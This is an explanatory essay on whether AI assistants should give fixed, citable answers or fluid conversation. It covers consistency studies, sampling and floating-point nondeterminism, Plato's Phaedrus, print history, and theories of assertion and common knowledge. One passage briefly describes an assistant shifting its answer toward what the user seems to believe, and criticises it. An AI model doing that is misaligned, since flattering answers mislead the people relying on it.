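# Should AI Assistants Give Fixed, Citable Answers or Fluid Conversation?

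## What makes an answer fixed, and how a chatbot produces a reply

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and it composes a new reply to every question. An encyclopedia's editors, by contrast, write an entry once, and every reader sees the same words, can quote them to others and can report errors. As people take more of their questions to assistants, librarians and researchers have begun to argue over how far assistants should follow reference works by giving answers that people can cite and that agree with one another, and by keeping records that outsiders can inspect.

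Suppose that in late May 2025 Aino, in Helsinki, asks an assistant "Who is the Pope?" and it answers Francis. A few days later Joris, in Utrecht, asks the same question and it answers Leo XIV. They argue, and each accurately quotes the assistant to the other. Aino asks again, but whichever name comes back, Joris can object that this is a new reply, not the one they were arguing about. With an encyclopedia, they could settle the argument quickly by opening the same entry and checking its date. If the entry named Francis, they would see that it was right until he died in April and the cardinals elected Leo in May.

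Aino's half of the story happened in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters put news questions to four assistants. According to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the pope was Francis after Leo had replaced him, and Copilot and Gemini told two Dutch broadcasters the same. The blog post *An AI Odyssey Part 2 Prompting Peril* (2026) describes a case with both halves. Two colleagues working with OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, wanted to know whether they could make the model reason for longer. One asked ChatGPT and was told no, while the other asked essentially the same question and was told yes, with the name of the API to use. The post lists several possible causes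 (the wording, the personal instructions in each account, the earlier conversation) but does not establish which was responsible.

A saved copy of Aino's chat would show what the assistant told her, but it wouldn't help anyone find out who is Pope. People who ask for "fixed" answers sometimes want a record of a reply and sometimes want the answer to a factual question, and the word has other meanings too.

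### Four meanings of "fixed"

Strictly, an answer is fixed if its text is saved unchanged and someone can open it again later. Aino's chat history keeps her answer this way, but Joris cannot open that history, and asking the assistant again may well produce different wording.

An answer can also be fixed in the sense that other people can open it. ChatGPT offers shared links for this. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows a snapshot of the conversation to anyone who has the address, while a link from a company's workspace opens only for eligible members of that workspace. Information can also be open to others without being kept, like a railway departures board that everyone on the platform can read but nobody can look up later in the day. A citable answer must be both kept and open to others, and it needs a date,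 a named source and an address where others can read it. A shared link supplies the address, but only for as long as its creator keeps the conversation and the account.

"Fixed" can also mean reproducible, which means that the same model gives the same words each time it receives the same input. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop with the randomness turned off may get an identical paragraph twenty times, then close the window and leave no record of it. Reproducibility also covers only the exact input, so answers to differently worded questions can contradict each other. A model could answer yes every time to both "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" and "Is this mushroom dangerous?"

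The mushroom eater needs answer consistency, where the substance stays the same across wordings, askers and days even if the text differs. Substance is much steadier than text. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 replies from the public web pages of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, sending each of 200 questions 50 times per product from each of two countries. Fewer than one pair of replies in a thousand matched word for word, yet two replies to the same question named the same first item 68% of the time. A product can also give fully consistent answers that differ from another product's. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, Perplexity listed the same three in all 100 of its replies, while ChatGPT and Gemini always put Kambala first, which Perplexity never listed.

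Answers can also be consistent without leaving a record. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations score 40 actions of US presidents twice a day for a month, each time in a fresh temporary chat, a mode meant to leave nothing in the user's history. In under 1% of same-day pairs, the same Claude model judged an action good for the country in one run and bad in the other. An ordinary user doing the same would have received steady judgments but had no record of them afterwards.

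How consistent an assistant looks depends on what counts as the substance of its answers. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compares what an expert would rely on: the label the model assigns to a document, the files it cites, and the passages it quotes. Two quotations count as the same passage if they overlap at the same place in the same document. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) uses a looser method. It put 15 questions about bird flu to two chatbots, 30 times in the original wording and again in five rephrasings. It scored the replies with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are close in meaning, and found both chatbots highly consistent overall. However, this measure can miss contradictions between similar sentences. An embedding may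 well place "The Pope is Francis" and "The Pope is Leo XIV" close together, while a comparison of labels would count them as contradictory.

### How a reply comes about

Aino typed four words, but the company's software puts them into a longer text, called the context, before the model processes them. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which the University of Virginia's guide for researchers describes as a hidden prompt that sets behaviour such as tone, role and safety limits. Earlier turns of the conversation follow, along with any facts about Aino that the assistant has stored. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the space for all this to a "working memory", as distinct from the text on which the company trained the model. Joris can type the same four words and still send a different input, and neither of them can see everything they sent.

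The software may also search the web and add what it finds to the context, a step called retrieval. This step matters most for the Pope question, because a model whose training text ends before May 2025 contains nothing about Pope Leo XIV and has to get the name from a page found by a search. If a search ran for Joris and not for Aino, that alone could explain their quarrel. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues left ChatGPT free to decide whether to search, it did so in most cases but not all. Search results can change too. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the discussion site Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, found that repeating a query returned either the same evidence or substantially different evidence, with little in between. The median overlap was 0.60, where 1 would mean identical sources. Answers can also differ when the sources are the same. When two ChatGPT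 replies used the same search query and cited the same sites, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured an agreement of only about 0.82 out of 1 between their ordered lists.

The software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters. The model then uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Temperature*, an online guide to using models, gives an example. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" has a probability of 52%, "floor" 25% and "couch" 13%, while "table", "bed" and "chair" make up the rest.

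The software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, so each draw affects all the later ones. If the reply opens with "No", the rest will mostly explain a no. Where yes and no start out about equally likely, a single draw could give two colleagues opposite answers, as it did in the blog post. Many current models write out some reasoning before the visible reply, and that reasoning is sampled in the same way, so the draw that decides the answer can happen where the user never sees it.

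Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. The model gives each possible token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the software divides every score by the temperature *T* before it turns the scores into probabilities, as Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, explains:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The figures for the cat are for a temperature of 0.8. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, so at 0.4 "mat" rises to about 76% and "floor" drops to about 18%. At 1.6 "mat" falls to about 34% and "chair" rises to 7%. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, a method that the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* calls greedy decoding. Temperature changes only how the software picks a token and doesn't affect the model's knowledge.

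Two runs of a chatbot on the same question rarely produce identical wording, even when the substance is the same, because each word is another chance to differ. If the runs have a 95% chance of choosing the same word at each step, the chance that they match throughout a 100-word reply is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Most of the differences will be harmless, such as "big" for "large", but a few will change the meaning.

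Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even with the temperature set to zero, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic. The setting is also not always available. The web pages that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested offer no temperature control, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the parameter from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Requests to that version that include the parameter now return an error.

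The remaining source of change is the model version, meaning one particular set of trained weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities. Companies replace these often. Between 22 September and 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company launched Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and on 30 November it retired Sonnet 4.5, after which requests to that model fail. A developer can at least name a version in each request and learn of its retirement in advance. Users of a chat page have less to go on. Vasilyev found three occasions in a single month when the system behind a chatbot's name appeared to change:

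- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system on 27 September 2026. Its comments became about three times as long and its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. On screen, the main sign that day was a renamed option.
- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different end date for its training data on six days, and on those days it also wrote longer comments and rated proposed reforms as less contested. Users could have noticed only by asking the model about itself.
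- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgments on five days in the week before its successor came out, then went back to normal. Vasilyev could not find the cause.

To work out why Aino got "Francis", someone would need her full context, the pages the search returned (if one ran), the settings and the model version. A record of these is called an audit trail. Her chat history shows little more than the question and the reply. Even a complete audit trail would lose some of its use once the company retired the model, because investigators could still read the record but could not rerun the request.

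### What people want from assistants

One camp wants assistants to keep conversations and make them citable. *AI chatbot conversations should be archived* (2025) is a blog post by a ChatGPT subscriber who had published a link to a conversation and learned from a reader that it no longer worked. The subscriber asks for export of single conversations, guarantees of how long the company will keep them, stable identifiers for citation, and optional version histories. The subscriber argues that the back-and-forth, in which people test assumptions and correct errors, is often the valuable part, and that word processors have long saved drafts routinely. This seems right for people who write or make policy with an assistant's help. Archiving would also let Joris read exactly what Aino read, though he would still have to look elsewhere to find out who is Pope.

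Others care less about the record than about consistency. The bird flu study holds that a chatbot which serves as a source of public information should at least give consistent answers when people repeat or slightly reword a health question. Otherwise people may get different advice depending on how they phrase things, and experts cannot grade the chatbot's accuracy, because there is no one answer to grade. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and consistency over time is good only while the facts stay the same. An assistant that told everybody in late May 2025 that Francis was pope would have been consistent but wrong, because the correct answer had changed only weeks before.

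Mike McArthur, a law librarian at Duke University, thinks people should treat a chat as conversation and consult the sources behind it. McArthur argues that legal citations point to something fixed, whereas an assistant's output resembles "a response rather than a record". *Epistemic accountability*, a note on AI in education, adds that students can ask a teacher to defend or retract a claim, that they can trace a textbook's statements to evidence, and that a human author who keeps making mistakes loses credibility. The note also says that an AI system has no accumulated track record by which a learner could judge it. That goes too far, since the broadcasters' study of some 3,000 replies is a track record of a kind. But given what Vasilyev found, such a record may describe a system that the company has since replaced. Citing only the sources doesn't always work either, because when an assistant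 weighs ten documents or works through a problem with someone, no single page contains the result.

The last position accepts variation because it serves the person asking. Karl Werder of the IT University of Copenhagen, writing in *The Challenge of Consistency in Generative AI* in Communications of the ACM, suggests that users may need to embrace the fluid nature of these systems, whose ability to rephrase makes them good at summary and explanation. Werder would still have scholars take their final definitions only from peer-reviewed work, which is close to McArthur's advice. The two views are reasonably compatible, since a child and a canon lawyer who ask about the Pope are better off with different explanations, as long as both contain the same name.

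In Werder's example, a ChatGPT-based research tool called ScholarGPT was repeatedly asked to define "stressor". It answered "a stimulus, event, or condition", then "a demand, event, or circumstance", then anything that causes stress. A general reader would take these as three ways of saying the same thing, but to a psychologist they are different concepts, since a demand requires something of a person and a stimulus need not. A study using one definition might count cases that a study using another would leave out.

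## Philosophical arguments for fixed writing and for live conversation

Werder's psychologists need a definition whose words stay the same. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates argues that staying the same is one of the main faults of writing (trans. Harold North Fowler, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914). Some of his complaints about scrolls also apply to chatbots, but others don't.

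### Socrates' complaints, tried on a chatbot

Socrates tells of Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented letters and offered them to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answered that people who rely on writing would stop exercising their memories, and because they would read many things without a teacher, they would seem to know a lot while knowing very little. Socrates sides with the king. He thinks writing is useful for reminding people of what they already know, and he compares it to a garden that a farmer plants for fun and that comes up in eight days. He compares conversation between someone who knows a subject and someone who is learning it to the farmer's real crop, which takes eight months.

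One trouble with a text, on this view, is that nobody can question it. A painted figure looks alive but gives no answer when people ask it something, and written words "always say only one and the same thing". A chatbot does better, since it will explain its reply in new words as often as the user likes. But Socrates imagines a reader who wants to know about the words already on the page. If Aino opens a new chat and asks why the assistant named Francis, the model usually has no access to the earlier reply. If she asks in the same chat, the model uses that reply as context and generates a plausible reason, which may have nothing to do with the actual cause, such as old training text and no web search.

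Some archives now advertise roughly what Socrates thought impossible, written documents that can answer questions. The European Parliament's archive has a chatbot built on Claude, and its website announced that the archives "now speak directly to citizens". In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi object that such tools can reach only the documents that people chose to digitise, and that each reply adds a new layer of interpretation. A visitor who tries the suggested question "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" gets a summary with references. The references are valuable, but the documents themselves still cannot answer questions.

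In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates also complains that a text reaches people who have no interest in it as well as people who understand it, whereas a good speaker knows whom to address and when to keep quiet. Assistants can partly do this, by declining certain requests and by pitching an explanation to the person asking, as far as the context reveals who that is. But Socrates wants speakers to study the different kinds of soul and fit their words to each only if they know the truth of the matter. The rhetorician Tisias, as Socrates describes him, also fits speeches to audiences, but aims only at what most people will find probable. An assistant that shifts its answer toward what the user seems to believe is closer to Tisias than to a good teacher.

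The last complaint is that a text under attack "always needs its father to help it", because it cannot defend itself. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list what people expect of adults who assert something: they will defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. They judge that advanced chatbots meet all of these expectations to an impressive degree. So a chatbot, unlike a book, can defend what it says, but its words have no father. Readers of a book can usually criticise the person who chose its words, even if that person is far away or dead, whereas nobody chose the words of Aino's reply.

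Thamus's worry that people will only seem wise applies to chatbots at least as much as to scrolls, although only trials that compare dialogue with text can show how large the effect is. The worry has also returned in universities, where generative AI, Herzog (2026) writes in *The text is not the product*, forces academics to rethink their assumption that text is what they produce and teach students to produce. Socrates would probably have agreed, since he wanted to produce people who understood something.

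### What print made possible

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein had a much higher opinion of fixed text than Socrates, though she was comparing printed books with manuscripts rather than writing with talk. Johns (2006), reviewing a later book, summarises the premise of her *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) as being that the press first let people produce huge numbers of substantially identical documents cheaply. Manuscripts had circulated in varying and often corrupted forms. According to Worden's summary of her argument in *Pens and Heads*, printed books supplied a common frame of intellectual reference.

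*Typographical disfixity* quotes Eisenstein's argument that the new schemes of the sixteenth century, once published, remained available for correction and refinement, and that later scholars could build on them instead of hunting for scattered fragments. She concludes, "Typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning." For example, if every astronomer in Europe owns the same printed table of star positions, one of them can announce that line 6 on page 40 is wrong, and the others can correct their copies. Handwritten copies have different mistakes, so a correction to one may be useless for the rest.

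Chatbot replies are more like the handwritten copies. If Joris points out the mistake, his assistant may well apologise and give the right name. But the correction stays in his chat, and the assistant can still tell Aino that Francis is pope.

Adrian Johns attacked Eisenstein's account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). According to Worden, Johns holds that piracy and plagiarism were widespread, and that readers could not know whether the author named on a title page would have accepted responsibility for the contents. In his view, books were as troublesome for readers as manuscripts had been, at least until the nineteenth century.

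Even the history of printing suffered from this, according to the reading notes in Whiki's *Johns 1998*. In 1588 a patriotic history by Adrien de Jonghe credited the invention of the press to Laurens Coster of Haarlem, on the word of an old man who claimed to have been Coster's servant. English writers who were fighting over control of the press repeated the story and added to it, one of them relying on a manuscript in Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen. So many English travellers went looking for traces of Coster that the owner of his old house erased the inscription on it. Antoine Augustin Renouard discredited the claim about two centuries later, when he examined the manuscript of de Jonghe's book and found that someone had firmly struck out the Coster episode and the printer had ignored the deletion.

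Print had preserved a falsehood as well as it would have preserved a truth. But Renouard could settle the matter only because an older fixed text had survived for comparison, which supports Eisenstein's view.

Johns's own explanation is that print became trustworthy because people built institutions around it. The Royal Society of London kept a register of who had discovered something and when, modelled on the register of the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade. It also asked selected fellows to "peruse" new books and report back, and most members relied on those reports. A passage from Johns in *the royal society and the profession of knowledge* adds another institution, the learned periodical, whose rules could limit the power of printers and booksellers. In the 2006 review, Johns praises the bibliographer David McKitterick for showing that standardisation was a cultural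 achievement in which the press was only one factor.

The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Worden thinks Eisenstein was less insistent about fixity than Johns claims. The historian Anthony Grafton had already complained, in a passage reproduced in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, that she played down how far texts could circulate in stable form before printing. But the Royal Society's register would have been worthless if its entries had changed from one reading to the next, so the institutions Johns describes needed fixed text. Fixity therefore seems necessary for this kind of shared correction, but far from sufficient. A company could store every chatbot reply permanently at its own address and still have nothing like the *Philosophical Transactions*, because nobody would have perused the replies.

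### Who answers for a chatbot's statement

Early modern readers wanted to know whether a real person stood behind a book. Many philosophers of language, of whom Robert Brandom is the best known, think that standing behind one's words is part of asserting something. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* draws on Brandom's work and gives the example of someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays. The speaker is responsible to the friend for the claim being true and for having a good reason to believe it.

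The linguist Emily Bender calls such undertakings public commitments, because we are on record as having made them. The slides for Bender (2024), *Meaning making with artificial agents*, give an example. A is wondering whether to take an umbrella and asks B if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks the umbrella is a good idea, and B protests, "I didn't say that." B is committed only to the claim that it is raining, but people can settle this only if they agree on which words B used.

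These ideas yield an argument against taking a chatbot's word for things:

1. People who assert something commit themselves to defending it when challenged and withdrawing it if it proves wrong.
2. Others can hold them to this only if they can establish what the assertion was.
3. Others also need someone who can answer for the assertion, and for whom being wrong has a cost.
4. An ordinary chatbot reply leaves no record that anyone but the user can open, and asking again produces a new reply.
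5. Neither the chatbot nor any person or company answers for the individual reply.
6. Therefore nobody can hold anyone to what the chatbot stated, and readers who trust it as they would trust a person's word are making a mistake.

If answers were citable, premise 4 would no longer hold, but the conclusion would still follow from premises 3 and 5. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a chatbot's statement commits nobody to anything.

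In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that chatbots cannot make assertions, because asserting requires being open to sanction by the people one deals with. Williams and Bayne spell out Butlin and Viebahn's conditions for this: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots arguably meet the first two conditions, since people notice how reliable they are and companies train them on human ratings. They fail the third, because nothing is good or bad for a system without interests. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it had made an assertion or suffered a penalty.

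Williams and Bayne find this too strict. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day meets only some of the requirements for adult assertion, but is doing more than making a noise. They place chatbots in a similar intermediate category, which they call proto-assertion. Cappelen and Dever (2021) would instead change the theory. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they sort accounts of assertion by whether they appeal to norms, causes, effects or commitments, and expect that a sufficiently abstract version could be made to fit machines. Williams and Bayne doubt that this would improve on existing theories. Proto-assertion seems a plausible account of what chatbots do, but it doesn't help Aino much, because when a toddler gets something wrong, people generally expect the parents to answer for it.

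Apologies show the same gap. *Beyond bullshit* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbot apologies are bullshit because a serious apology requires moral agency, which chatbots lack. In practice, a person who apologises for a mistake is expected to stop repeating it to others, but a model that apologises to Joris has not committed to avoiding the same mistake with Aino.

Perhaps, then, a chatbot speaks for the company behind it. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request is his, even though she says the words. The comparison works well where an organisation has endorsed the output in advance, as when a police department uses software to issue traffic fines. Williams and Bayne object that a general chatbot doesn't obviously speak for anyone in this way, because nobody at the company selects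 or reads its sentences.

Löhr also objects, using the example of an imaginary household assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner. It fails to turn on the oven at six, and Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that it still has to learn. Amazon would be answerable if the assistant made racist remarks or never improved, but hardly for a single failure like this. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or admit that we have no language for what they do, and prefers to extend it. But the example depends heavily on the assistant still learning. A company trained and tested the model that told Aino about Francis before putting it on sale, so "it still has to learn" would be a poor excuse. Holding the chatbot responsible might get her another apology, but it is hard to see what else she would gain.

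Bender divides the responsibility more finely. When Google displays a passage from a Library of Congress page as the answer to a question, the library is committed to the passage in its full context, and Google is committed to its being an answer. If Google answers the question of which language is the ugliest, it also commits itself to there being an ugliest language. On this account premise 5 is too strong, because a company that presents replies as answers takes on some responsibility for them, whatever courts decide about its liability. But when the model composes the text itself, no one like the library is committed to the wording, and the company's general responsibility doesn't give Aino anyone who can explain or defend the particular sentence.

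A person can also take responsibility for an AI's reply. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, proposes that every published text should be traceable to an accountable human, such as an editor who checks an AI-written passage and signs it. Readers would then be relying on the editor, so the argument above would no longer apply.

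A record can be enough without such a person if readers can judge for themselves whether it is true. When Phaedrus accuses Socrates of inventing the Egyptian story, Socrates answers that people in the old days were content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it spoke the truth. *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) describes the opposite view, that information has a chain of custody and we trust it because we know who said it. A source like the oak is good enough for learning the Pope's name, since anyone can check the answer against the Vatican's announcement. It is not good enough for someone who wants to know whether a lump needs a biopsy and cannot judge the evidence. That person needs a doctor's word, which even a perfect transcript of the chat would not replace.

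Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that in high-stakes matters an AI system could assert or deny a claim only if it supplied a certificate that the public can inspect and contest, such as a bundle of cited records and a computation that others can audit. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined". Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, similarly outline ways to audit the chains of inference behind public statements. Both proposals require much more than a saved reply, and both need people with the time and skill to do the checking.

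### Identical answers in private

Even if an assistant gave everyone the same correct answer, people would still lack what philosophers and economists call common knowledge, which a public notice provides. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in *Convention* (1969), where he used it to explain how people coordinate.

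Take two climbers, Sara and Mika, who meet in a bar and agree to climb a ridge at six the next morning if the mountain hut is open. Neither has the other's number. The climb needs two people, and it is worth 2 points to each of them. Staying in bed is worth 0, and walking to the trailhead alone costs 3. If *p* is the chance that Mika turns up, Sara should go only if

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 0.6.

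In the morning Sara and Mika each privately ask an assistant whether the hut is open, and each learns that it is. Sara is 80% sure that Mika asked and 70% sure that, if he did, he got the same answer. She therefore puts the chance that he was also told the hut is open at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is too low for her to set out. If the assistant were perfectly consistent and Sara knew this, her estimate would rise to 0.8, so consistency helps. But Mika is making the same calculation about her. If he thinks there is only an even chance that she asked, he will stay at home, and if Sara suspects this, so will she. Neither of them then climbs the ridge, even though both got the same true answer in the same words.

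If they had both been listening in the bar when the hut's warden announced the opening, none of these doubts would have arisen, because each would have seen the other hear it. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies and advertisements during widely watched broadcasts in the same way. The audience learns the message and also learns that everybody else has received it.

Private answers could come close to creating common knowledge if it were publicly known that all climbers ask the same assistant every morning and that it gives them all the same answer. The replies would not be enough without those public facts. An encyclopedia entry doesn't create common knowledge by itself either, since readers cannot see who else has opened it. But Joris can send Aino the link, and once they are discussing the page, both know they are looking at the same text. An assistant's reply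 in a public thread can serve the same purpose.

Conversation builds a smaller shared record. Löhr, following Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, notes that statements nobody challenges become common ground, which the speakers may then take for granted. In a chat, though, only one user and a piece of software share that common ground, and much of it may be lost when the user starts a new chat.

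### The case against fixing answers, and version histories

An example in the *Phaedrus* illustrates one drawback of fixed text. Socrates imagines a man who knows which drugs warm the body, cool it or cause vomiting, but not whom to give them to, when, or how much. Phaedrus says that doctors would think the man crazy for calling himself a physician. A printed page about a drug has a similar limitation. It can list doses by age and interactions with other medicines, but it cannot ask the reader a question or notice that the reader has misunderstood. An assistant can do both, which for many practical questions may be more useful than giving an answer that other people can quote.

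Fixed text also goes out of date. An encyclopedia printed in March 2025 will always list Francis as the current pope, and so will a saved chat from that month. Kevin Kelly's essay *Fixity vs Fluidity* (2012) responds to the writer Nicholas Carr's praise of the fixed printed page by describing the benefits of fluid text as well, and it leaves room for forms in between.

Writing can also carry authority it has not earned. Socrates thought that anyone who expects writing to be clear and certain must be "an utterly simple person", and the long survival of the Coster story suggests that many people have expected this. Citable AI answers could make the problem worse, because a date, a source and a permanent address would make a reply look like an encyclopedia entry even if no editor had read it. Fixing the answer can also hide how uncertain it was. If a model would answer yes in three runs out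 of five and no in the other two, someone who opens a saved "yes" would miss the doubt that asking five times would reveal.

Version histories meet some of these objections. Wikipedia's entries change constantly, but the site keeps the earlier versions, each with a date and an address, so Aino and Joris could each cite the version they had read. Jülich's certificates work similarly, because a claim's status applies to a particular moment and can change as the public record does. A history can also reveal doubt, since readers who check it and find that editors have changed a sentence back and forth ten times will know to be careful with that sentence.

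Srivastava's scheme would add names to the history. In one example, a person signs a first version, the model's draft gets its own signature, and the person then signs the edited text, which links back to the draft. Readers could then see what the machine contributed and who accepted the result. Srivastava concedes that users may find signing tedious and that someone could fake the edits.

A version history also needs something that persists while the wording changes, such as an entry with a title, and chatbot replies have nothing like that. To give them a history, the company would have to decide which questions count as the same, keep an entry for each, and put somebody in charge of corrections, which would in effect mean running an encyclopedia. The assistant could still ask a patient about age and other medicines and explain the dose in plain words, while linking to the dated entry so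 that the patient's doctor could check what the advice was based on.

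## Why the same prompt can produce different text, and how engineers prevent it

The patient's doctor could also try to check the advice by asking the same assistant the same question. With ordinary sampling, the wording would almost certainly differ. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but the text still often changes between runs, mainly because of how computers add numbers.

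### How a rounding error becomes a different sentence

Computers do a model's arithmetic in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, explains the effect with a format that keeps three digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1253.4, which this format can only store as 1250. In a longer sum, the size of the error depends on the order of the additions. Take 1230 + 23.4 + 23.4 + 23.4, which comes to exactly 1300.2:

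- Adding from left to right gives 1250, then 1273.4, which rounds to 1270, then 1293.4, which rounds to 1290.
- Adding in pairs gives 1250 for the first pair and 46.8 for the second. Together they make 1296.8, which rounds to 1300.

Three digits is close to the precision of many real models, which run in the BF16 format and keep between two and three decimal digits. More digits reduce the problem but don't remove it. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders in a much more precise format, and got 102 different totals.

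On a server, the order of addition can change because of other people's requests. To save time, the server groups requests into a batch and processes them together on a GPU, a chip with many small processors that work in parallel. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two processors, in which each request needs the sum of a row of four numbers. If there is only one request, the software splits its row between the processors, so each adds two numbers and the two results are then added together. If there are four requests, each processor can take whole rows and add them from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would therefore produce 1300 when the server is quiet and 1290 when it is busy.

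Engineers had often blamed the variation on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of numerical precision, and responds with a simple test. It multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. When a model writes text, the order of addition usually doesn't depend on which processor finishes first, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same replies, but users can't control what requests other people send.

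These errors are usually too small to matter because the most likely token stays ahead, but they can change the output when two tokens are close. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model in one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the software picked a different word and the model continued from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests first alone and then among other traffic to measure how quickly replies diverge. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but after the first difference most pairs of replies diverged again almost immediately.

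Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different texts, the most common of them 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city.

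### How often the answer changes as well

Rounding can also change the substance of a reply, though far less often than its wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen model with 30 billion weights at three levels of server load. The text changed with the load on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. The share of correct answers stayed at about 94% at all three loads, so a company that checked only the overall score would have missed these changes. Whether a pupil got the right answer to one of those 33 problems might have depended on how busy the server was.

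Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each near-tie between possible next tokens can change the text that follows. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero. They ran them on 12 set-ups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its reply to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, compared with 211 for a similar model that does not reason at length.

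The 9 points amount to fewer than three answers, because the test contains only 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Even a 1-point variation is a nuisance for researchers who run a test once and compare models that differ by a point or two. Yuan and colleagues advise them to sample many replies if they have the resources, and to report the average with error bars.

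### Adding in the same order every time

One remedy is to keep more digits. When Yuan and colleagues switched from BF16 to FP32, a format with about seven decimal digits, the reasoning model's replies diverged on 2.2% of the 500 problems, down from over 90%. However, FP32 needs twice the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the replies diverge.

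Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the GPU routines so that they add each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch, a property known as batch invariance. With the new code, all 1,000 Feynman texts matched. The new code is slower because it can no longer pick the fastest way to divide the work. In Zhao and colleagues' example, it would have to split every row in two even when four rows already keep both processors busy.

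The two main open-source programs for running models on servers, vLLM and SGLang, soon added modes of this kind. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reported a moderate slowdown and recommended SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Later tests with larger models found much larger slowdowns.

| Software and date | Test | Cost of identical text |
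|---|---|---|
| vLLM with the new routines, September 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short replies from a model with 8 billion weights | 42 seconds instead of 26 (55 before improvements) |
| SGLang, September 2025 | LMSYS: 256 requests to a model of the same size | 34% longer on average |
| vLLM, August 2026 | Zhao and colleagues: 300 requests to a model with 235 billion weights | 124 seconds instead of 37 |
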